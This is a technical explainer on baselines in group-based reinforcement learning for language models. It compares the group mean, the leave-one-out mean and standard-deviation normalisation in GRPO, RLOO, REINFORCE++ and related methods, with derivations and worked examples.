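# Baselines in group-based reinforcement learning for language models: the group mean, the leave-one-out mean and batch-level normalisation

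## Policy gradients, baselines and why several answers are sampled per prompt

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, either to fit a model's answers to human preferences or to improve its reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Many methods sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with an average. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and REINFORCE++ are well-known examples. They differ in which average they subtract from the reward and in what, if anything, they then divide by.

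### The training loop

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the whole family as one algorithm. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw $B$ prompts from the training set.
2. Sample $G$ answers to each prompt from the current model. The $G$ answers to one prompt form a group, and all $N = B \times G$ answers together form the batch.
3. Give every answer a reward.
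4. Turn the rewards into an update direction, move the model's parameters a small step that way, and start again with the changed model.

The reward can come from a checker or from a reward model, a separate network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one human annotators prefer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a simple checker that returns 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise. Both methods normally give one reward for the complete answer and none for the individual tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole answer as a single action, and the algebra below does so.

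### The REINFORCE gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The expected reward on that prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Training should move $\theta$ along the gradient of $J$. Nobody can compute that gradient directly, because the sum runs over every possible answer. But $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, by the chain rule, and so

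$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model produces, so we can estimate it easily by sampling answers, multiplying $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each one by its reward, and averaging the results. Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Statisticians call the vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the score of the answer. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score is also a sum over tokens.

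The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose every reward is positive, say 10 for a bad answer and 11 for a good one. The update then pushes strongly towards every sampled answer, good or bad, and the effect of the small difference in reward shows only after averaging over many samples.

### Why subtracting a baseline is allowed

The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying by the score. What makes this legitimate is that the score averages to zero over the model's own answers:

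$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one, so a parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for each token.

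With a baseline $b$ subtracted from the reward, the expected update is $\mathbb{E}[r \cdot \text{score}] - \mathbb{E}[b \cdot \text{score}]$. If $b$ is independent of the answer $y$ given the prompt, the second term factors into $\mathbb{E}[b] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{score}]$, which is zero. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state in *Shrinking the Variance* that the gradient estimate for a whole batch stays unbiased provided each answer's baseline is independent of that answer. The baseline can therefore be random or badly wrong, and it can depend on the prompt or on the other answers to it.

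A baseline that depends on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from can bias the gradient estimate. The group mean does depend on that answer, because it includes the answer's own reward with weight $1/G$, but the only effect is to scale the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$.

A toy example shows how a baseline can reduce the noise in a gradient estimate. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly, and two possible answers, each with probability ½. The right answer has reward 1 and the wrong one has reward 0. Their scores are +½ and −½, and the true gradient is ¼. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of ½ or 0. With a baseline of ½, it gives ¼ whichever answer is sampled, so the estimate has no noise.

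The previous example favours subtracting the expected reward. If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 instead, the true gradient is 0.09, and the scores are +0.1 for the right answer and −0.9 for the wrong one. Subtracting the expected reward, 0.9, then increases the variance of a one-sample estimate from 0.0009 to 0.0576, because the rare wrong answer's large score is multiplied by −0.9 instead of 0. The constant baseline that minimises the variance here is 0.1.

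Zeng and colleagues explain why practice ignores this. The variance-minimising baseline depends on the squared length of the score, which is expensive to compute, so the standard shortcut drops the score and asks only for the number closest to the reward in mean square. Since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \big(b - \mu(x)\big)^2,$$

that number is $\mu(x)$, the model's true expected reward on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues spell out an assumption under which the shortcut is exact: for a given prompt, the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. The toy model with its 0.9 breaks this badly. A language model has an enormous number of right and wrong answers to most prompts, so the tie between rarity and reward is probably much looser there. The evidence that Zhou and colleagues offer for the assumption is indirect: algorithms that use $\mu(x)$ as their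 baseline have worked well.

### From a value network to an average

$\mu(x)$ is also unknown, so it has to be estimated. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017), the algorithm that dominated early work on training language models from human feedback, trains a second network for this. This network, called the value network or critic, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, and its predictions serve as the baseline.

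*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, raises two objections to the critic. First, the critic is typically another model about as large as the one in training, so it needs a correspondingly large amount of memory and computation. Second, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model.

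They also tested how much the critic contributed. PPO's λ setting controls how much its advantage estimates rely on the critic's predictions rather than the reward the answer received. Relying more on the critic lowers the variance but introduces bias. In their runs with Llama-7B models on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training reward fell steadily as that reliance grew, and the best setting was λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so gradient noise is less of a problem than in the settings PPO was designed for. Across their datasets and models, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

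A critic used only to supply a baseline can be replaced by sampling several answers to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. This needs no second network, and the estimate always refers to the current model. However, the extra sampling takes time, and an average of a few rewards is noisy. When a model solves a prompt half the time, the mean of 4 binary (0 or 1) rewards has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the mean of 64 has a standard deviation of about 0.06. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Zeng and colleagues say much of today's training uses 16 or fewer, even at industrial scale.

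Williams's 1992 update rule, REINFORCE, already included a baseline, $b$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the "OR" in the name stands for "offset reinforcement", the reward minus $b$. One early choice of $b$ was a running average of all rewards so far, which is the same for easy and hard prompts. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), a workshop paper that used the Travelling Salesman Problem as its test, instead draws several samples for the same input and computes each sample's baseline from the others. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

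In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues applied that estimator to language models under the name RLOO, and GRPO appeared the same year. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed taking the statistics from the whole batch instead of from each group. Also in 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes GRPO's division by a standard deviation.

### Two meanings of "biased"

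Papers in this literature regularly call each other's methods biased, and they don't always mean the same thing.

Bias can mean gradient bias, where a method's expected update points in a different direction from the gradient of expected reward. Liu and colleagues object that GRPO's divisor causes this bias by giving some prompts more weight than others.

The other meaning of "bias" concerns the advantage, a single number equal to the reward minus the baseline, possibly divided by a scale. The ideal advantage of an answer is $r - \mu(x)$, and the advantage error is the gap between an estimate and that ideal. Hu and colleagues call GRPO "biased" in this sense. They prove that, for an answer whose ideal advantage is $\epsilon$, the expected value of GRPO's estimate is not $\epsilon$. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studies the advantage error,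 and limits its claim to groups with mixed rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 and no divisor, the error averages zero over all groups. It has a consistent sign only after excluding the silent groups, in which all answers received the same reward and every advantage is therefore zero.

An error in the advantages does not necessarily bias the gradient. In plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, every advantage is off by exactly $\mu(x)$, but the expected gradient is correct. The gradient can also be wrong when the average advantage error is zero. If $G = 1$ and the baseline is the group mean, the baseline is the answer's own reward. That reward equals $\mu(x)$ on average, so the average advantage error is zero, but every computed advantage is also zero and the model learns nothing.

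A rescaling multiplies the expected gradient by a constant, so a change in the learning rate can undo it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the expected gradient under the group mean as $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. The learning rate can correct for this only if the constant is the same for every prompt. If one prompt's gradient is doubled and another's halved, each still has the right direction for its own prompt, but their sum generally differs in direction from the true gradient, which is a form of gradient bias.

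### Two decisions, five methods

Consider a batch of three prompts with four answers each and a checker that returns 0 or 1:

| Prompt | Rewards | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Middling | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Easy | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 |

Here $B = 3$, $G = 4$ and $N = 12$. Seven of the twelve answers are right, so the batch mean is 7/12, or about 0.58. The easy prompt's four answers all get the same reward, so subtracting the group mean leaves no learning signal from that group. The difficulty labels are based on the sampled answers and may not reflect how hard the prompts are for the model. For example, a model that solves a prompt half the time has a one in four chance of getting exactly one of four answers right.

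Methods differ in what they subtract from these rewards. For the one right answer to the hard prompt, subtracting the group mean of 0.25 gives a centred reward of 0.75. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean, which is the average over the *other* three answers and is 0 here, gives 1. Subtracting the batch mean of 0.58 gives 0.42. Some methods then divide the centred reward by the standard deviation within the group or across the batch, and others leave it undivided.

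| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | Group's standard deviation |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Nothing |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out mean | Nothing |
| REINFORCE++, basic form | Batch mean | Batch's standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Group mean, then the batch mean of the results | Standard deviation of those results across the batch |

The basic form of REINFORCE++ works with a single answer per prompt, but the other four need at least two.

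The methods also differ in ways the table leaves out. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, and Dr. GRPO also drops this division. Most methods penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, some inside the reward and some as a separate term. To allow several update steps on the same answers, GRPO and REINFORCE++ follow PPO in weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clipping the effect of large changes. At the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling, so clipping did not affect the gradient in that original GRPO run.

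## Group mean and leave-one-out mean: the same direction, a different length

In the hard group with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 under the group mean and 1 under the leave-one-out mean. The wrong answers have advantages of −0.25 and −1/3. Each group-mean advantage is three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage. In a group of G answers, the factor is (G − 1)/G, whatever the rewards.

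### The leave-one-out update

RLOO updates the model along

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Besides Kool and colleagues, *ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradient estimation for binary variables, credits Salimans and Knowles (2014) with this estimator.

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that every sampled answer is used twice here, since its reward helps form the baseline for the other answers and its own gradient term enters the average. They contrast this with RAFT, which also samples several answers but trains only on the best one.

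### The identity

Write $\bar r$ for the group mean and $b_i$ for the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards. The total reward of the group is $G\bar r = r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so

$$r_i-\bar r \;=\; r_i-\frac{r_i}{G}-\frac{G-1}{G}\,b_i \;=\; \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

This is arithmetic and needs no assumption about the model or the distribution of rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026) give essentially this proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, but the result is older than GRPO. *ARMS* attributes it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends using it in code, where computing one mean, subtracting it from every reward, and dividing the final sum by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives exactly the leave-one-out update.

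| Group size $G$ | Group-mean update as a fraction of the leave-one-out update | Learning-rate multiplier that compensates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.143 |
| 16 | 0.938 | 1.067 |
| 64 | 0.984 | 1.016 |

The $G-1$ is the same as in the sample variance formula. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, start from the fact that the score averages to zero, so the policy gradient equals the covariance between reward and score. The leave-one-out update is the standard unbiased estimate of that covariance, which divides by $G-1$. The group-mean update divides by $G$ instead.

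To check this, write $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$ and $\bar s$ for the average score in the group. Then

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,s_i=\sum_i r_i s_i-G\,\bar r\,\bar s.$$

The first sum, $\sum_i r_i s_i$, has expectation $G\,\nabla J$. In the product $\bar r\,\bar s$, only the pairs that match a reward with its own answer's score contribute to the expectation, which is $\nabla J/G$. This product is subtracted $G$ times, so the total has expectation $(G-1)\nabla J$. Dividing the total by $G-1$ therefore gives the gradient in expectation, while dividing by $G$ gives $(G-1)/G$ of it.

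### Why including the answer's own reward does not turn the gradient

The usual argument for baselines requires the baseline to be independent of the answer, and the group mean isn't. A slightly more general lemma covers it. Suppose the baseline is

$$w\,r_i+c_i,$$

where $w$ is a fixed number and $c_i$ is independent of answer $y_i$ given the prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-w r_i-c_i)\,s_i\big]=(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]-\mathbb{E}[c_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=(1-w)\,\nabla J.$$

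Only the term $w r_i$ in the baseline depends on the answer. Multiplying it by the score function and averaging gives $w\nabla J$, so subtracting it scales the expected update by $1-w$ without changing its direction. For the group mean, $w=1/G$, so the factor is again $(G-1)/G$.

The identity is stronger than the lemma because it holds for each group's update, not just for the average update. The two updates from any given group are parallel, so using the group mean shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, and leave-one-out has no advantage in signal-to-noise ratio. The lemma applies more widely, to any average that contains the answer's reward with a fixed weight, including the batch mean.

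The lemma requires the weight on an answer's own reward to be fixed, so it doesn't apply to a group's median or maximum, where that weight depends on how the rewards turned out. It also fails if the trainer decides when to stop sampling based on the rewards, for instance by stopping at the first right answer. Leave-one-out then loses its guarantee too, because the number of other answers depends on the current one.

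### "Biased" against "unbiased"

Descriptions of the two baselines usually distinguish them by bias. The documentation of Flux, a small training library, says "Unlike mean baseline, LOO is unbiased". The *RLOOAdvantage* page in the documentation of Twinkle, another library, likewise presents leave-one-out as a way to reduce bias. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* gives the identity, including the factor, and soon afterwards says that a mean which includes the answer itself "introduces bias". *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) also says that subtracting the plain mean gives a biased policy-gradient estimator.

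These statements are true if "unbiased" means that the expected update equals $\nabla J$ exactly. Lambert is right that leave-one-out keeps the estimator "exactly unbiased" in that sense. But by that standard, halving the update would also count as bias, and researchers don't apply it consistently. In *ViRA*, a paper on agents that zoom into large photographs, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the "unbiasedness" of an update whose expectation is $n$ times the gradient, where $n$ is the number of answers per input. The factor of $n$ appears because they sum over the answers instead of averaging, and it is harmless for the same reason that $(G-1)/G$ is. Neither baseline biases the direction of the expected update as long as all groups are the same size.

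The two baselines give different advantages. If one answer is held fixed and the others are redrawn, the group-mean advantage averages $(G-1)/G$ times the ideal value $r_i-\mu(x)$, while the leave-one-out advantage averages exactly the ideal value. With a success probability of ½ and $G=4$, the ideal advantage of a right answer is 0.5. The group mean gives it 0.375 on average, and leave-one-out gives it 0.5. However, the group-mean advantage has the smaller mean squared error, 0.0625 against 0.083, because an average of four rewards is less noisy than an average of three. Comparing advantage errors can therefore favour either baseline, depending on whether the average error or the squared error is used, even though the direction of the update is the same.

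Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) are more careful in *LE CRITIQUE*. They say the group mean "technically" gives a biased estimator, then show that the bias is only a constant rescaling. They also note that independence is sufficient but not necessary for a baseline to be harmless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the RLOO and Dr. GRPO expressions identical up to a scaling factor.

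*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares the group mean to being "graded on a curve that includes your own score". The comparison is good if the reader also knows that such a curve shrinks everybody's distance from the average by the same proportion. The guide tells practitioners to expect a slightly cleaner run from RLOO and no difference in kind. With equal groups and no divisor, even "slightly cleaner" overstates the difference. Flux's documentation errs the other way by listing RLOO as having higher variance than GRPO. Changing only the baseline does multiply the variance by $(G/(G-1))^2$, but it multiplies the squared length of the expected update by the same factor.

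### When the constant matters

Under plain gradient descent, the constant only changes the step size. Switching from the group mean to the leave-one-out mean at $G=16$ is equivalent to raising the learning rate by 6.7%. At $G=2$ it is equivalent to doubling the learning rate, which could affect a comparison of the two methods without retuning.

Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, removes even that difference. It keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by $c$, so $m/\sqrt v$ stays the same. The small constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero, does not scale with them, but its effect is negligible unless the gradients are also tiny.

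Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation also cancels the constant, so standardised RLOO equals GRPO, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves.

Adam can't cancel the constant when the loss has a second term that doesn't contain the advantages. This term is usually the KL penalty, which penalises drift from the reference copy. If the penalty is a separate term with coefficient $\beta$, using the group mean shrinks the reward part of the gradient but not the penalty part. Relative to the reward, the penalty then has $G/(G-1)$ times the weight it has with the leave-one-out mean, or twice the weight at $G=2$.

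Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used groups of 8 and a separate KL coefficient of 0.01. For an undivided group-mean advantage, the equivalent coefficient with the leave-one-out mean is about 0.0114. The difference is small, but a careful comparison of the two baselines should still correct for it. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out, needs the same correction.

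The alternative is to put the penalty inside the reward, as Ahmadian and colleagues do:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The baseline then acts on the reward and penalty together, and the constant multiplies both. Swift does this by default for RLOO, while the GRPO style keeps the penalty as a separate term. Two runs that use each method's usual configuration therefore differ in both the baseline and the placement of the penalty, and either could explain a difference in their results.

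The constant $G/(G-1)$ can also affect training through gradient clipping, which many training programs use to shorten any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. Suppose the limit is 1 and the leave-one-out gradient has length 1.5 at $G=2$. The program shortens it to 1 but leaves the group-mean gradient at 0.75, so the group-mean step is 0.75 times as long as the leave-one-out step instead of half as long. Because clipping affects some steps and not others, no single change in the learning rate makes the two runs match unless the group-mean run's limit is also divided by $G/(G-1)$.

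The identity still holds when PPO clips probability ratios. PPO takes the smaller of two terms that are both proportional to the advantage, and multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which one is smaller. However, the claim that leave-one-out is unbiased no longer holds after clipping.

Han and Hu study the common case where the software that generates answers assigns slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. Engineers correct for this with probability ratios, which they limit to reduce noise. If they limit the ratio separately for each token, the weighted score no longer averages to zero at each token, and the remainder can correlate with the reward. This generally biases the update, and using the leave-one-out mean instead of the group mean doesn't help, because the two resulting advantages are still proportional.

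### Groups of unequal size

The constant is only a constant if $G$ is the same for every prompt. If prompt $x$ has $G_x$ answers, and the trainer averages within each prompt and then across prompts, the expected update under the group mean is proportional to

$$\sum_x \frac{G_x-1}{G_x}\,\nabla J_x,$$

where $\nabla J_x$ is the gradient for that prompt. Prompts with few answers now count for less, which is a gradient bias.

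Suppose a batch has two prompts, one with 2 answers and one with 16, and the two prompts' gradients are perpendicular and equally long. Leave-one-out weights the gradients equally, so the expected update points halfway between them. The group mean weights them by 0.5 and 0.94, which turns the expected update about 17 degrees towards the larger group. With 8 and 16 answers, the turn is only about 2 degrees, so the effect is serious mainly when some groups are very small.

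If the trainer instead averages over all answers in the batch, leave-one-out weights each group in proportion to its size $G_x$, so larger groups count for more. The group mean makes the weights proportional to $G_x-1$, which increases the difference. With groups of 2 and 16 answers, the larger group has 8 times the weight of the smaller under leave-one-out and 15 times under the group mean.

Groups end up with unequal sizes when a trainer gives hard prompts more samples or loses some answers to time limits. Feng and colleagues' method produces unequal groups by design. Their models act as agents in simulated households and a simulated web shop, where one attempt can take up to 50 steps. The method compares complete attempts at a task, but it also finds situations that occur more than once across the attempts, such as the same page of search results, and treats all the actions taken there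 as a group. It scores each action by the discounted reward that follows.

The sizes of these groups depend on where the agents go. Without a divisor, a situation that occurs twice has a factor of ½ and one that occurs eight times has a factor of 7/8. Feng and colleagues prove that their undivided advantage is a rescaled leave-one-out advantage and say that the learning rate can absorb the factor. This is correct for the complete attempts, which come in groups of 8, but the argument doesn't apply to the situation-level groups, because their factor varies with group size.

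Multiplying each group's advantages by $G/(G-1)$ removes the dependence on group size without a real drawback, but it doesn't make these groups unbiased. One attempt can pass through the same situation twice, and the reward that follows the earlier visit then depends on what the agent does at the later one. The other results in the group are therefore not all independent of the action being evaluated, so leaving out only that action's own result isn't enough to remove the bias.

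### When the other answers' rewards contain the current answer

The leave-one-out mean works as a baseline because the other answers' rewards don't depend on the current answer. This isn't true for some objectives, where an answer's value depends on the rest of its group.

One is max@K, the expected reward of the best of $K$ answers, which is the natural objective if the user will sample several answers and keep the best. Takashiro and colleagues start from a signal $s_i$ that measures how much answer $i$ improves on the best of $K-1$ others, averaged over the possible choices of those others. (From here on, $s$ stands for this signal, not the score.) Subtracting the average of the other answers' signals is not as safe as it looks, because answer $i$ is one of the competitors used to compute those signals.

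For $K=2$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer. The chance that at least one of two answers is right is $1-(1-p)^2$, so the correct update is proportional to $(1-p)\,\nabla p$. When answer $i$ is right, it lowers the signals of the other right answers, because they no longer improve on it. The baseline for a right answer is therefore too low on average, and its advantage too high. The expected update becomes proportional to

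$$\Big(1-p+\frac{p}{G-1}\Big)\nabla p.$$

With $G=8$, the error is under 2% for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time. For a prompt that it solves 90% of the time, which should have little weight under this objective, the update is 2.3 times its correct size. Using the group mean of the signals doesn't help, since by the identity it only multiplies the update by 7/8.

Takashiro and colleagues' remedy is a leave-two-out baseline. To compute the baseline for answer $i$, they recompute the signal of every other answer $j$ using only competitors other than $i$ and $j$, then average these signals. This requires $K\leq G-1$.

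For rewards (1, 1, 0) with $K=2$, the signals are (½, ½, 0), and ordinary leave-one-out gives advantages of ¼, ¼ and −½. Leave-two-out gives zero for all three, because every pair from this group contains a right answer, so swapping one answer for another changes nothing. In training runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding this baseline to a signal that had none cut gradient variance by 77.4% on average.

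Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, extend the approach to any weighted average of sorted rewards, which covers the median, the average of the worst outcomes, and the average of the top few. The advantage of answer $i$ is the average objective over all subsets of size $k$ that contain it, minus the average over all subsets of size $k$ that don't. When $k=1$, each subset is a single answer, so the advantage is the reward minus the leave-one-out mean. The subset averages have closed forms, so calculating them takes little more computation than sorting the rewards.

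The same problem can arise when the objective is simple but the reward itself refers to the other answers. Li and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*, train models that continue a video from a first frame. The frame may leave the outcome open, for example whether a falling cloth will touch an object, and the training data contain one recorded outcome per frame. A reward for matching the record teaches the model to produce the likelier outcome every time. Li and Chen want the model to produce each outcome as often as it really occurs, so in the simplest version of their reward they subtract the share of the other generated videos that have the same outcome:

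$$r_i=\text{match}_i-\frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{same}_{ij}.$$

Here $\text{match}_i$ is 1 if video $i$ agrees with the record, and $\text{same}_{ij}$ is 1 if videos $i$ and $j$ agree with each other; each is 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$ and a sound baseline, the model's frequencies converge to the true frequencies.

The mean of the other rewards is not a sound baseline here. Each of those rewards includes a small deduction for agreeing with video $i$, so subtracting their average cancels part of video $i$'s own deduction. The effective $\lambda$ falls from 1 to $(G-2)/(G-1)$ with either the group mean or the leave-one-out mean. By Li and Chen's formula for two possible outcomes, an outcome with a true probability of 0.6 then settles at about 0.62 with $G=8$, 0.65 with $G=4$, and 0.70 with $G=3$. Their remedy is to recompute the other videos' rewards without video $i$ and use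 the average of those as the baseline.

The correction made little difference in the paper's experiments. The gap between generated and simulated landing times of falling objects, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.241 with the corrected baseline and 0.243 with the group mean. However, those runs used $G=8$ and a more elaborate reward that favours rare outcomes, and for that reward the theory predicts a shift of only about 0.001 in the outcome frequency. The result is therefore little evidence of how much the correction matters for the simple reward or for smaller groups. A diversity bonus that rewards a language model's answers for differing from one another has the same structure as the simple reward and would need the same correction.

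## Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what is optimised

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, generally changes the direction of the expected gradient, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction when the groups are of equal size.

In the hard group, with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the standard deviation is 0.43, and dividing by it turns the advantages 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. In the middling group, (1, 1, 0, 0), the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages go from ±0.5 to ±1. The division therefore multiplies the hard group's update by 2.31 and the middling group's by 2. The easy group has a standard deviation of 0, so its advantages would be 0 divided by 0. Programs either add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the advantages 0, or skip the prompt, as *Future-KL Regularized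 GRPO* (2026) notes.

### The update from one group

Suppose a checker returns 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, with $0<k<G$. The group mean is $k/G$. The variance of a list of zeros and ones is its mean times one minus its mean, so the group's standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Before the division, each right answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong answer one of $-k/G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score of the right answers and $\bar s_-$ the average score of the wrong ones ($s$ stands for the score again here). The undivided update is

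$$\frac1G\Big(\frac{G-k}{G}\,k\,\bar s_+-\frac{k}{G}\,(G-k)\,\bar s_-\Big)=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

This is Dr. GRPO's update, and RLOO's is $G/(G-1)$ times as long. GRPO divides by $\sigma$, which leaves

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any model and any group size. Their description of $\sigma$ as the length of the update is exact only in their one-parameter model, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length also depends on how far apart the two average scores are.

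### From one group to a new objective

Dividing a group's update by a positive number doesn't change its direction. The change of direction appears only when we average the updates, first over the groups that one prompt could produce and then over prompts.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, carry out the first average. Suppose $m$ of the other $G-1$ answers are right. GRPO then gives the current answer one advantage if it is right and another if it is wrong. Call the difference between these two values $\phi_m$. Only this difference matters, because a constant added to both acts as a baseline. The expected update for fixed $m$ is therefore $\phi_m\nabla p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly. Averaging over $m$ gives

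$$w_G(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w_G(p)=\sum_{m=0}^{G-1}\phi_m\binom{G-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^{G-1-m}.$$

So for a single prompt with binary rewards, GRPO's expected update points along the true gradient. But the weight $w_G(p)$ depends on $p$, so summing the updates for prompts of different difficulty generally gives a different direction from the true gradient.

The weight has a simple form when the group is large. The group mean then approaches $p$ and the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update approaches

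$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Plain policy gradient increases the average of $p$ over prompts, whereas GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) arrives at the same objective and notes that this transform is a standard tool in statistics. The observed share of right answers in a sample is noisier when $p$ is near ½ than when it is near 0 or 1, and taking $2\arcsin$ of the share's square root makes the noise roughly the same at every $p$.

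An update can improve one objective while worsening the other. Suppose it raises one prompt's success probability from 5% to 12% and lowers another's from 55% to 45%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the sum of the arcsine terms rises by 0.256 − 0.200 = 0.056, so GRPO's objective increases.

Davis and Recht are not very concerned about this. With only one prompt, maximising either objective is the same problem, because the arcsine term always increases with $p$. With many prompts, a model flexible enough to solve all of them every time maximises both. They compare the choice of objective to choosing between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the better option depends on the task, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain success rate. Their argument about the optimum is correct, but training usually stops well before a model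 solves every prompt, and until then the weights affect which prompts improve first.

Clipping doesn't remove the weighting. For binary rewards, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives a form of GRPO's clipped objective in which $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplies the difference between the clipped terms for right and wrong answers.

### How much weight hard and easy prompts gain

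The table gives the weights for three levels of difficulty. Without the division, the weight on $\nabla p$ is the same for every prompt. The last two columns give the large-group coefficient of the difference between the right and wrong answers' average scores.

| Success probability $p$ | GRPO's weight on $\nabla p$, large groups | GRPO's weight on $\nabla p$, $G=8$ | Coefficient without division, $p(1-p)$ | Coefficient with division, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
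|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.048 | 0.22 |

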